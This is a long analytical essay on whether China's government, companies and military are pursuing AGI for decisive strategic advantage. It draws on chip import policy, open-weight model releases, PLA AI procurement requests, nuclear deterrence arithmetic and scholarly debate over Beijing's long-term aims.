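Low spending would matter less if Chinese engineers found a cheaper way to AGI. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* describes how DeepSeek has already cut the cost of running models by activating only part of the network for each token. Liang told investors that the main gap with American laboratories was in high-quality training data, which takes time more than money or chips, and that half of his core researchers were labelling it. He was raising funds for a company short of chips, so he had a reason to say that chips were not the problem. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns Americans against focusing so much on the sources of their own lead that they overlook how China might use different strengths. But if China's leaders believed superintelligence would settle the balance of power, they would be unlikely to leave their companies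 so short of money while waiting for a cheaper method.

### Signs of central direction

The government directs capital towards AI. In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the securities regulator had largely stopped approving share listings outside "hard tech" fields such as chips and AI. People involved said this was meant to concentrate capital on strategic technologies. The article, republished by Hindustan Times as *How China Is Girding for an AI Battle With the U.S*, describes a whole-nation effort with billions of dollars from state-owned enterprises, private companies and local governments, as well as a lot of waste.

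Such a policy strengthens an entire industry. A race to superintelligence would also require somebody to choose a winner, and Beijing has not done so. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, complained that China has "far too many" companies doing the same work on foundation models, whereas the United States has perhaps three. He expected competition to reduce the field to three or four, but he would not need to wait for that if the state had picked DeepSeek to build AGI for the nation.

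The state has not combined the companies' computers either. The national computing network is a poor substitute for one large cluster, and RAND found that the allocation of AI chips to companies was inefficient. No known Chinese laboratory brings together the best people from DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance and gives them the country's best chips. The institutes in Beijing and Wuhan that pursue AGI with state support are far too small to do this.

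China's treatment of its AI researchers looks more like that of a country in a race. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, fearing they might reveal confidential information or be arrested and used as bargaining chips. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Such rules would fit a secret crash programme, but they are weaker evidence of one in China than elsewhere, because Chinese local governments have also collected the passports of many schoolteachers and bank employees. DeepSeek's researchers have also kept publishing, whereas physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission in the early 1940s. That silence helped convince a Soviet scientist that the Americans were working on a bomb.

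### Turning away Nvidia chips

The chip shortage makes Chinese behaviour hard to interpret, but Beijing's limits on chip imports are more informative because it chose to impose them.

In the summer of 2025, Chinese trade negotiators pressed Washington for access to advanced chips, and the American government allowed Nvidia to resume sales of its H20, a weakened chip made for China. Chinese officials then urged companies not to buy it. In September, according to the Financial Times, the internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. In November, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres would have to use only domestic chips, and that those less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones. In January 2026, however, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of the more powerful H200.

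A government racing to build AGI would want every usable chip at once, wherever it came from, but one that wants self-reliance has a reason to turn some foreign chips away. Huawei can improve its chips and software only if Chinese companies buy them. RAND describes this as a trade-off between better models soon and resilience to sanctions later. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance* notes that the emphasis on AI sovereignty is fairly recent. Earlier official documents called for international cooperation, and American restrictions persuaded many people in China to make their AI industry sanctions-proof.

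Self-reliance could, however, help China in a longer race. The Wall Street Journal wrote that China was preparing for a "protracted" contest, and a country that depends on its rival for chips can lose that contest whenever the rival stops selling. An example with invented numbers shows when protecting domestic chipmakers would help. Suppose China could import 10 units of computing power every year, while its own industry makes 1 unit in the first year. Domestic output grows by 20% a year if imports are allowed, and by 60% if they are banned, because Chinese customers then have to buy at home.

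| Year | Supply that year, imports allowed | Supply that year, imports banned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 11.7 | 4.1 |
| 7 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| 9 | 14.3 | 42.9 |

The ban gives China less compute each year than allowing imports would until the seventh year, and less in total until the ninth. Under these assumptions, a leader who expected AGI by 2030 should allow imports, while one who expected it in the 2040s could sensibly ban them. Beijing has chosen a milder version of the second policy. This suggests that its leaders do not think the next few years will be decisive. They may still hope to win a race later, or they may only want to protect their economy from sanctions, since either aim would lead to much the same policy.

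### The House report on open-weight models

The two House committees describe Chinese ambitions differently. In their November report, they call the release of open-weight models a "deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". They compare it to the spread of cheap Huawei equipment through American telephone networks. Congress later had to spend $5 billion to replace that equipment. The committees recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems.

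Chinese models have become popular. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission counted over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen by March 2026, more than from any other family on the main site for sharing models. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), 60% of American traffic in August on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because companies that use a single supplier have little need for it. But its figures also exclude everyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers.

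The committees cite several pieces of evidence that this is a strategy. The State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a state academy have written about combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help developers survive heavy losses. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. The committees conclude that customers are starting to pay for what was at first almost free.

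This is good evidence that Beijing approves of open release and hopes to gain influence from it, but weaker evidence that Beijing planned it. Liang was defending open source in interviews in 2024, before the State Council adopted its AI Plus policy, which supports open-source projects. The researchers' phrases describe what Chinese models might achieve, and they come from an academic paper rather than a government order. Heavy losses are common among AI companies in both countries, and according to the leaked account, Liang thought DeepSeek was not far from making a profit.

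### The commercial explanation

Companies have their own reasons to give models away. In remarks quoted by UTS (2025), an Australian university, Liang argued that a closed model would protect a company only briefly, because competitors would catch up, as they did with OpenAI. He said his company's lasting advantage was its employees' knowledge and its culture, so it lost nothing by publishing. Publishing also earns researchers the respect of their peers, which helps a company recruit.

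DeepSeek makes its money from customers who pay to use models on its computers instead of running them themselves. In February 2025 it calculated that a day's use of its models would bring in about $562,000 at full price, or some $205 million a year, although its actual income was much lower. Liang reportedly gave investors a rough figure of hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue from businesses in 2026. Alibaba has a similar plan on a larger scale. It hopes that developers who build on Qwen will rent its cloud. Wu called Qwen the "Android of the AI era", after the phone software that Google gives away because it brings users to its paid services.

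The American customers in the House investigation also chose Chinese models for commercial reasons. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, told the committees that they compared models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Uren thinks the committees are vague about the security risks and that the greater danger is American laboratories losing to models that are good enough and much cheaper.

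Their dependence may also be easier to end than the comparison with Huawei suggests. Anysphere, which built its main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Replacing a model can take months, but unlike replacing Huawei's equipment, it doesn't require removing hardware from towers. A customer who has downloaded a model can also keep using it whatever Beijing does. China could withhold future versions, which would hurt most if no good American alternative existed by then.

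### Giving away a monopoly

Even if the committees are completely right, they are describing an attempt to win customers and make them dependent. That could give Beijing leverage, much as its control of rare earths does, and it fits the aim of leading in AI, but it fits badly with seeking decisive strategic advantage. A country following the dominance doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe would keep its best models and methods to itself so that rivals couldn't catch up. Chinese companies publish theirs, often with papers explaining how they work, so OpenAI's engineers can study them the same day.

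If the committees have described Zhipu's model correctly, a Chinese company gave everyone, including the American armed forces, a tool for cyberattacks comparable to one that an American company had held back. Anyone can remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. A government stockpiling cyberweapons for a surprise attack would want to stop such a release, to keep its advantage and to prevent criminals from using the model against Chinese banks.

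However, open release may suit only a country that is behind. A follower has few secrets worth keeping and can gain users, reputation and free improvements by publishing. If Chinese companies took the lead, they would have more to lose by publishing, and the Commerce Ministry's proposed controls on AI exports would give Beijing a way to stop them from doing so. Openness in 2026 is therefore good evidence that Beijing is not hoarding AI now, but it is only weak evidence of what Beijing would do with a lead. If Chinese companies began to release less, it would be hard at first to tell whether the reason was strategic or commercial, because Alibaba already keeps some of its most capable Qwen models closed so that it can charge for them.

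## How the armed forces plan to use AI

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Party, so its plans are a better guide to the leadership's aims than company founders' speeches. It wants AI for almost everything it does and has publicly advertised many of those wants. To give China decisive strategic advantage, the PLA would have to be able to use AI to disarm a nuclear power. So far it has mostly asked for AI to help it find ships, submarines and satellites, make decisions faster and deceive its enemies, all of which would be useful in a war over Taiwan.

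### Intelligentized warfare

PLA theorists divide military modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation supplied tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatisation connected them through data links and computer networks, so that a ship could fire at a target that only a satellite had detected. Intelligentization (智能化) adds AI to interpret the data and help commanders act on it. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) describes intelligentized warfare as building AI into weapons, command, logistics and "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to destroying it.

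Xi Jinping made the idea part of the Party's line in his October 2017 report to the Party Congress, which called for faster "military intelligentization" (军事智能化). The government's July 2019 defence white paper cautiously described intelligentized war as only on the horizon. In October 2020 the Central Committee told the PLA to pursue all three stages together, and in 2022 Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces. The PLA's rules for fighting are harder to study because it has not published the trial outline for joint operations it issued in November 2020. Outsiders therefore rely on textbooks, speeches and procurement notices.

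PLA doctrine holds that the side with better information wins. According to *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), the PLA plans to paralyse an enemy by striking the sensors, communications and headquarters that hold its forces together, an approach the PLA calls "system destruction warfare". In a related concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", AI helps to identify the enemy's weak points and direct strikes against them.

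A simple example shows why speed matters so much. Suppose a satellite spots an American destroyer moving at 30 knots. If officers need an hour to identify it and launch a missile, the ship could be anywhere within 30 nautical miles of its first position. If software cuts the delay to ten minutes, the radius is only five miles. Leaving out the missile's flight time, the area to search is

π × 30² ≈ 2,827 square nautical miles after an hour

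π × 5² ≈ 79 square nautical miles after ten minutes

The missile then has to search only one thirty-sixth as much sea. None of this requires AGI, since a program that recognises ships in satellite images would save most of the time.

### Goals for 2027, 2035 and 2049

| Date | Official goal | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Achieve the "centenary goal" | 100 years since the PLA's founding |
| 2035 | Basically complete the modernisation of the armed forces | The Party's date for basic modernisation of the country |
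| 2049 | Have "world-class" armed forces | 100 years of the People's Republic |

Daily Excelsior's *China’s deepening civilian, military AI ties pose challenge to US* says the second and third goals are the purpose of "military-civil fusion", the policy of using civilian companies and universities to strengthen the PLA. Chinese leaders have never publicly defined "world-class". The Pentagon has taken it to mean a force equal to America's, or better in some respects. Such a force would make China extremely powerful but would not enable it to disarm the United States.

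The 2027 goal is also vague in public, but the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power, published on 23 December 2025, divides it into three parts. By then the PLA must be able to win a "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan, achieve a "strategic counterbalance" against the United States in nuclear and other strategic fields, and deter and control other countries in the region. The first part is limited to Taiwan, an island of 23 million people, so it is narrower than decisive strategic advantage despite the similar wording. The second is to balance American power, a much more modest aim than overcoming it. The Pentagon concludes that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, which does not mean that China has decided to start one.

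According to FDD's *China's Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025), the Pentagon found in the same report that the PLA was relying more on AI and improving its ability to operate far from China. FDD is a hawkish Washington think tank, but even its summary presents AI as one emerging technology among several.

The 15th Five-Year Plan continues these goals. In its recommendations for the plan, the Central Committee called on the PLA to achieve the centenary goal on schedule, build unmanned and intelligent forces faster, learn to counter other countries' drones, and make better use of data. It also called for stronger "strategic deterrence" forces, a term that includes nuclear weapons, to preserve global strategic balance and stability. These passages don't mention general AI, and the final plan's clause on it is outside the military chapters.

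### What the PLA has asked companies to build

The best public evidence of what the PLA wants from AI is its own requests for proposals. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found them with keyword searches and a language model, used a model to translate them, and then read many themselves, checking the Chinese text. Their study concentrates on command, sensing, targeting, communications and cyber operations, and largely leaves robots, autonomous vehicles and satellites for later work.

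| Task | Examples of requests |
|---|---|
| Sensing | Recognising submarines from sonar; predicting currents and underwater temperatures |
| Targeting | Combining radar, satellite images and video to track ships; helping missiles tell targets from clutter |
| Command | Predicting unrest and political tension from news and social media; helping commanders plan a response |
| Drones | Controlling more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles |
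| Space | Working out satellites' orbits and likely abilities; jamming their signals |
| Cyber operations | Hunting and tracing intruders; testing the strength of encryption |
| Influence | A library of material for deepfakes, in at least ten languages; finding out what might sway particular people |

PLA theorists give unusual weight to influence operations. They write of a "cognitive domain" of emotions, beliefs and reasoning. In their view, a country might win in this domain without much fighting, by persuading the enemy's public that resistance is hopeless or by misleading its leaders. One unit requested a system to model how rumours and opinions spread through online networks, presumably to help operators plan campaigns. Another request was for portable deepfake equipment in Tibet, so some of this technology is meant for use inside China.

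Most of these projects had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months. None was for a major weapon. The PLA seems to be trying many things cheaply, expecting some to fail, which is a sensible way to learn what AI can do. If it thought one system would decide the next war, it would probably spend more on that system and keep it out of public tenders.

The study excludes classified requests, does not count requests by task and cannot show whether any product worked. The original documents are no longer online, and the researchers withheld references to them because the material is sensitive, so outsiders can't easily check their reading. If the PLA had a secret programme to build superintelligent weapons, it probably wouldn't appear in public tenders aimed at small companies. The requests are strong evidence that the PLA wants the capabilities they include, but only weak evidence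 that it doesn't want others.

### Who supplies it

Another CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, used 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 to identify who won the contracts. The notices named 1,560 winning organisations, and the study investigated the 338 that had won at least twice. Nearly three-quarters of those 338 were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies without declared state ownership. They won 764 contracts, or about three each.

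State-owned companies and research institutes with long ties to the PLA still led the field. The shift towards private companies also began before the study. In 2021 CSET found that most of 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the PLA were private technology companies founded after 2010. It is unclear how much the fusion policy contributed to this shift, because a military that wanted image recognition would have had to turn to the companies that were good at it even without the policy.

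DeepSeek's models spread quickly through these projects. In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that required tools based on DeepSeek's models. McFaul and Bresnick give several examples in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that worked with DeepSeek and could carry out "intelligent attack". In August another unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, writing documents, analyzing flight paths and comparing images. Other units planned to use DeepSeek to command groups of unmanned vehicles and to support psychological operations.

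DeepSeek gives its models away, so these documents don't show that the company does military work or even knows about the projects. But anything Chinese companies achieve in pursuit of AGI will probably become available to the PLA. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, writes that the Party treats advanced AI from commercial developers as essential to modernising the military. American planners therefore have good reason to worry about Chinese frontier models even if nobody in the PLA is thinking about superintelligence.

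### Nvidia chips

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's November 2026 report links the PLA's demand for Nvidia chips to intelligentized warfare. It concludes that China is trying to evade export controls to obtain the semiconductors that "underpin its intelligentization drive" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*). The Taiwanese news site Newtalk reports that procurement records from 2019 to 2025 show PLA-related units seeking Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips for cybersecurity, AI development and nuclear simulation. The nuclear simulation could be for work on warheads, but it could also be for reactor or radiation calculations.

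Independent evidence supports the general finding. Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* examined 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. In October, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which researches military aircraft and missiles, bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan ($123,000), although it has been on an American trade blacklist since 2001. It had also signed five contracts that year to rent computing power from Chinese companies. Not everything a military university buys is for weapons, and the two chips were for its management school.

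McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American chips between 2023 and 2026. They think this refutes the claim by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American hardware. They want tighter export controls, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but they admit that they can't tell from their documents how many American chips the PLA uses.

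The PLA requests given as examples are for small numbers of chips. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to help model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. At 40% of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about 99 years to repeat GPT-4's training, but they are enough to run an existing model or a specialised simulation. If the PLA had made 300 requests of this size and received everything it asked for, it would have 4,800 chips. That is about a twentieth of the number in one large American cluster of 2024, and the chips would be scattered among many units. This evidence suggests that the PLA is using models built by others, and if it is trying to train a frontier model of its own, the work does not appear in public records.

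### The PLA's own doubts

Chinese military writers are often less confident about AI than the Americans who write reports on them. In a 2024 CSET study, Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare and found that the writers worried about basic technical problems.

The PLA has limited data for training AI. Models learn to recognise an enemy's ships or tactics from examples, but the PLA has not fought a large war since 1979, and the information it has is often held in separate systems that do not work well together. Testing is also difficult, since an exercise can't fully reproduce an enemy who jams sensors and feeds software false information. Neural networks are also opaque, and a commander who can't see why a system recommends an attack must either trust it blindly or spend time checking, which loses the speed that was the reason for using it.

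Such articles may exaggerate problems that their writers want funding to solve. The study also came out before the PLA began asking for DeepSeek. Better models make translation and image analysis easier, but they are no easier to understand, and they do not supply data from a naval war that has not happened.

The PLA's command culture is another obstacle. Party newspapers have complained for about a decade about officers with the "five incapables" (五个不会), meaning they cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. Commanders also share authority with political commissars, and Party committees make major decisions collectively. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is especially keen on software that advises commanders because it doesn't trust its officers' judgment. Such software may be the wrong remedy, because weak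 officers are the least able to notice its mistakes. The researchers also warn that leaders who rely on these systems could misread American signals in a crisis and escalate by mistake.

The Party also distrusts its officers' loyalty and honesty. Some units have asked for AI that searches phones for signs of gambling, or monitors people's posts and their use of software that evades censorship. It is often unclear whether the targets are soldiers or civilians. Purges have removed many senior officers, including Li Shangfu, a defence minister who had previously run the department that buys equipment. In 2023 that department asked the public for information about corruption in its contracts since 2017. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general.

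PLA authors can hardly discuss these cases freely. Frightened officers have a reason to hide failed tests of AI systems, and corrupt ones may buy systems that don't work. Xi may still find machine advice attractive because software, unlike a general, doesn't belong to a political faction.

### A war over Taiwan

Probasco and colleagues see a persistent effort to offset American strengths. China's submarines are noisier than America's, so the PLA wants AI to help it hear quiet ones. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2026 report has a full chapter on China's efforts to narrow the American advantage under the sea. American forces also depend on satellites, so the PLA wants to track and jam them. These abilities would matter most if American ships and submarines came to Taiwan's defence.

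The PLA's equipment and behaviour are consistent with these plans. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the PLA displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets at a parade in September 2025. On 17 January 2026, a PLA surveillance drone flew over Pratas, a Taiwanese-held island in the South China Sea, for four minutes. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) reports that this was possibly the first confirmed PLA violation of Taiwan's territorial airspace in decades. The PLA also practised faking the signals that aircraft use to identify themselves, which analysts saw as a rehearsal for war.

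Some American assessments go further. According to Fox News' *China military reaches 'war footing' with new missile silos*, the Commission judged in 2025 that AI and the nuclear build-up were turning the PLA into a force "capable of fighting and winning a war against the United States". It pointed to an AI-powered electronic warfare system that could reportedly detect and suppress American radar as far away as Guam and Alaska. If the Commission is right, China could win a war near its own coast, which would be a disaster for Taiwan and severely damage American alliances. But the United States would still have its nuclear weapons and its economy, so China could not dictate to it.

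A Chinese conquest of Taiwan could affect the AI contest, because the island makes most of the world's advanced chips. But the chip factories rely on foreign machines, materials and engineers, and might not survive an invasion. Beijing has claimed Taiwan since 1949, so AI isn't needed to explain its interest in the island.

The United States, Israel and Ukraine already use similar software to sort intelligence and help select targets. McFaul and Bresnick write that Chinese leaders hope AI will narrow the gap with the American military or even let the PLA overtake it. This is good evidence that Beijing wants to lead in military AI, as Washington does.

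### AGI in military writing

The authoritative public texts on intelligentized warfare, from Xi's congress reports to the 2019 white paper, describe AI as improving weapons, networks and commanders. None of them treats AGI as a technology that would win wars by itself.

PLA writers may have come closest to such a claim with the idea of a "battlefield singularity", which the American analyst Elsa Kania described in 2017. These writers predicted that combat could become too fast for human minds to keep up, and that armies would have to hand more decisions to machines. The term comes from speculation about superintelligence, but the prediction concerns the speed of fighting. Machines do not need superintelligence to outpace people, since quite simple programs already trade shares faster than people can follow.

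PLA authors have also discussed AGI in newspapers and journals, as officers elsewhere do, but these articles don't commit the PLA to anything. Zhu Songchun compared AGI to the atomic bomb, but he runs a civilian institute and was seeking funding. A speech on AGI by Xi to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, or a section on AGI in a doctrinal textbook would be better evidence of a military plan. The secret 2020 outline could conceivably contain such a plan, but the PLA wrote it two years before ChatGPT, when few governments took AGI seriously.

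### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

AI might help China prevent American nuclear retaliation by finding submarines, guiding interceptors towards incoming missiles, or breaking into the networks that carry a president's orders. Some of the PLA's requests come close to these tasks, especially those for detecting submarines and for observing satellites in high orbits, where the United States keeps its missile-warning satellites.

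But China would need complete success. Suppose eight American ballistic missile submarines are at sea, China must destroy all of them at about the same time, and its chance of destroying each one is the same and independent of the others.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all eight | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 4 |
| 90% | 43% | 0.8 |
| 99% | 92% | 0.08 |

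Even with a 90% chance of destroying each submarine, at least one would probably survive, and one can carry up to 20 missiles with several warheads each. No rational leader would accept those odds. But this calculation treats each submarine's survival as independent of the others', which may be too reassuring. If AI found a new way to detect submarines, it might expose all eight at once, and the chance of destroying them all would then be close to the chance of destroying one. Superintelligence might matter in this way, and the limits of present sonar are not enough to dismiss the possibility. The navy could respond, however, with decoys, quieter boats or different patrol areas.

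China would also have to deal with about 400 American missiles in underground silos. An attacker usually plans on two warheads per silo in case one fails, so China would need about 800. It has about 600. The Pentagon expects it to have about 1,000 by 2030, which would leave about 200 for everything else. The Americans could also launch their missiles before the Chinese warheads arrived. AI can't reduce this shortage by finding targets, because the silos' positions are already public. China would need far more warheads, or defences that could stop hundreds of missiles at once.

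There is no public sign that the PLA is using AI to build such defences or to hunt American missile submarines across the world's oceans. One unit wanted a "global underwater marine environment dynamic analysis system", which could support such a search. It would use satellite measurements of the sea's height and temperature, which also help with ordinary navigation and sonar. The PLA also has reason to look for the American attack submarines that would sink its invasion fleet, and the same sensors would work for both kinds of submarine. Its underwater work is therefore the part of its AI programme most worth watching for signs of a larger aim.

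China has also been expanding its nuclear forces. According to the Commission's 2025 report, it has built about 350 new silos for intercontinental missiles and increased its stockpile of warheads by 20% in a year. In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If China's leaders expected superintelligence to make nuclear weapons useless within a few years, they would have less reason to spend so heavily on silos, unless they wanted a safeguard in case they were wrong. The simpler explanation is that they expect nuclear deterrence to last and want a stronger deterrent, partly so that the United States will hesitate to fight for Taiwan.

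## National rejuvenation by 2049 and the question of world domination

The Party's largest declared goal is "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation" (中华民族伟大复兴), which it promises to complete by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. This goal includes prosperity, military strength and union with Taiwan. Scholars disagree about whether it also includes replacing the United States as the world's leading power.

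### The goals for 2035 and 2049

At the October 2017 Party Congress, Xi Jinping divided the remaining work into two stages. China would "basically realize" socialist modernisation by 2035 and become a great modern socialist country by mid-century. CSIS's *Xi Jinping’s 19th Party Congress Speech Heralds Greater Assertiveness* notes that the goals for the first stage were mostly domestic. The only one about China's international role was to become a global leader in innovation.

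The 2022 Congress kept both stages. According to Xinhua's *CPC outlines China's overall development objectives for year 2035* (2022), the goals for 2035 include joining the world's most innovative countries and raising GDP per person to that of a "mid-level developed country". That sounds modest, but China has 1.4 billion people. The phrase has no official definition. If it means $25,000 a person in today's money, China's economy would be worth

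1.4 billion × $25,000 = $35 trillion

The American economy was worth about $30 trillion in 2025 and would reach about $37 trillion by 2035 if it grew by 2% a year. China's economy could therefore become roughly as large as America's if China met its goal, even though the goal doesn't mention America.

The Chinese government (2017) listed five goals for the middle of the century. Four are domestic, such as "common prosperity" and better government. The fifth is to become "a global leader in terms of composite national strength and international influence". The Chinese word is *lingxian* (领先), which means leading or ahead, and it could describe one of several leading countries or the single leader. The official English version of Xi's *Hold High the Great Banner of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics* (2022) translates the same word as "leads the world". Neither translation implies that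 China could dictate to all other countries.

Xi's 2017 remark about the world stage also sounds stronger in English. Carnegie Endowment (2020), which argues that China used to disguise its ambitions and now asserts them openly, quotes him as saying that China must "take center stage in the world". In Chinese, he spoke of an era in which China moves ever closer to the centre of the world stage (日益走近世界舞台中央). He welcomed this, but he did not say that China would be the only major power.

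### A scale of aims

The Party could hold any of the aims below, and each calls for a different kind of AI.

| Aim | What success would mean | AI that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping power at home | No organised rival to the Party | Censorship and surveillance software, which it already has |
| Control of Taiwan and disputed territory | Beijing governs Taiwan, and neighbours stop contesting its claims at sea and on land | Better sensors, drones and targeting |
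| Primacy in Asia | American forces leave, and neighbours defer to Beijing on major decisions | The same, plus AI in factories and shipyards |
| Leading influence over world rules | Beijing has more say than Washington over international bodies, standards and finance | Models that people all over the world use |
| Domination of other great powers | The United States, Russia and India cannot resist Beijing's orders | Superintelligence that can defeat nuclear retaliation, if that is possible |

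A state needs decisive strategic advantage only if it seeks to dominate other great powers. Minran Liu of the University of Queensland argues in *We want to know what China wants*, published in Pearls and Irritations, that regional dominance, global dominance and invasion are different intentions rather than degrees of the same threat, and that each would need a different response from Australia.

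China may nevertheless have to achieve its regional aims first. In the podcast *Will China replace America on the world stage?* (Kagan, Czin and Hass, 2026), Robert Kagan says that China can't run the world unless it can at least run its own region. Fletcher (2026), in an analysis for the Lowy Institute, has no doubt that China hopes for a position in Asia as dominant as America's in the Western Pacific, but thinks its powerful neighbours and its economic and political problems stand in the way. Superintelligence is one of the few things that might let a country dominate the world without first dominating its region.

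### Doshi's case for a strategy of displacement

*The long game* (Doshi, 2021) argues that China has been trying to displace the United States since the end of the Cold War, first in Asia and now worldwide. Rush Doshi was a Brookings fellow before he worked on China policy in the Biden administration.

He built a database of Party documents, including the memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior officials. He found many of them in bookshops in Taiwan and Hong Kong and on Chinese shopping sites. The Party ranks its instructions, with the "line" (路线) above the "guideline" (方针) and the guideline above the "policy" (政策), so he could trace how the most authoritative ones changed. To show that China has a grand strategy, he looked for strategic ideas in these texts, institutions capable of coordinating them, and behaviour that matched.

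In Doshi's theory, a leading power controls other states through coercion, inducements and legitimacy. A rising power first weakens that control ("blunting") and then builds its own control over its neighbours. It is safe enough to do the same worldwide only after both steps. Doshi finds that Beijing moved from one strategy to the next when events changed its view of American power.

| Period | Events | Strategy | Examples |
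|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–2008 | Tiananmen, the Gulf War, the Soviet collapse | Blunt American power in Asia | Sea mines, submarines and anti-ship missiles; joining regional bodies in order to stall them |
| 2008–2016 | The global financial crisis | Build a Chinese order in Asia | Aircraft carriers; the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank; the Belt and Road programme |
| Since 2016 | Brexit, Donald Trump's election, the pandemic | Expand worldwide | Leadership of international bodies; bases abroad; AI and quantum computing |

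The military history is his best evidence. China put off buying aircraft carriers, which would have been costly and vulnerable, and built cheap weapons to keep the American navy away. After 2008 it bought the carriers. The wording of the texts also changed, from "hiding capabilities and biding time" to "actively accomplish something".

Doshi's evidence for the global stage is thinner. It relies heavily on Xi's phrase "great changes unseen in a century" (百年未有之大变局), which describes the state of the world and could introduce a warning as easily as a plan. He writes that a fully realised Chinese order "might" involve American troops leaving Japan and Korea and the end of American alliances in Asia. In one of the boldest visions he describes, China wins over the developing world and then surrounds the industrial countries. He attributes this vision to popular writers and says more authoritative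 sources are less sweeping. His most humiliating picture of America's future, as a deindustrialised exporter of commodities, comes from the American writer Michael Lind.

Doshi admits that many specialists doubt that China has any grand strategy. He quotes Wang Jisi, a former dean at Peking University, who says that no amount of thought would produce a strategy that covered all of China's interests. Doshi also thinks the Pentagon official Michael Pillsbury overstated the case in a bestseller claiming that China has had a secret plan for global hegemony since 1949. Mastro (2022) reviewed the literature and found a similarly wide range of scholars, from those who believe in a scheme to make China the sole superpower to those who emphasise its weaknesses.

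### Kang, Wong and Chan's case for limited aims

*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Using 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, it finds that China is a "status quo power" that cares most about the stability of its regime, its borders, its sovereignty and its foreign trade.

According to the study's introduction, reprinted in Pekingnology's newsletter article *What Does China Want?*, the researchers used computer-assisted text analysis to track goals in *People's Daily* and *Qiushi* articles over time and studied three expressions: 斗争 (struggle), 东升西降 (the East is rising while the West declines) and 无意取代美国 (China does not mean to take America's place). They found little mention of global leadership or hegemony, and frequent statements from top leaders that China seeks neither.

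They also argue that China's aims are old, and that almost every major issue Beijing cares about today goes back at least to the Qing dynasty in the nineteenth century. China's GDP rose from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023, but they find that its claims did not grow with it. They conclude that a hostile American military posture in the Pacific is unwise and may create needless tension.

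### What can official words prove?

In *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), *International Security* printed four letters criticising the article, with a reply from Kang, Wong and Chan. In one letter, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) objects that the data show only what China says it wants. Kang, Wong and Chan concede in the article that nobody can know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric, but they argue that Beijing teaches these statements to children in primary school, so it must at least want its own people to believe them. Gruffydd-Jones replies that a government may not itself believe what it wants its people to believe.

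Pekingnology offers a better defence. After telling 1.4 billion people for decades that China will never seek hegemony, the government would find it harder to seek hegemony openly. The newsletter also complains, fairly, that many analysts believe Beijing's threats and dismiss its promises as lies. But promises of peace are less informative than threats because, as one of the newsletter's readers points out, an aggressive government would make them too. Imperial Japan, for example, called its empire a "co-prosperity sphere".

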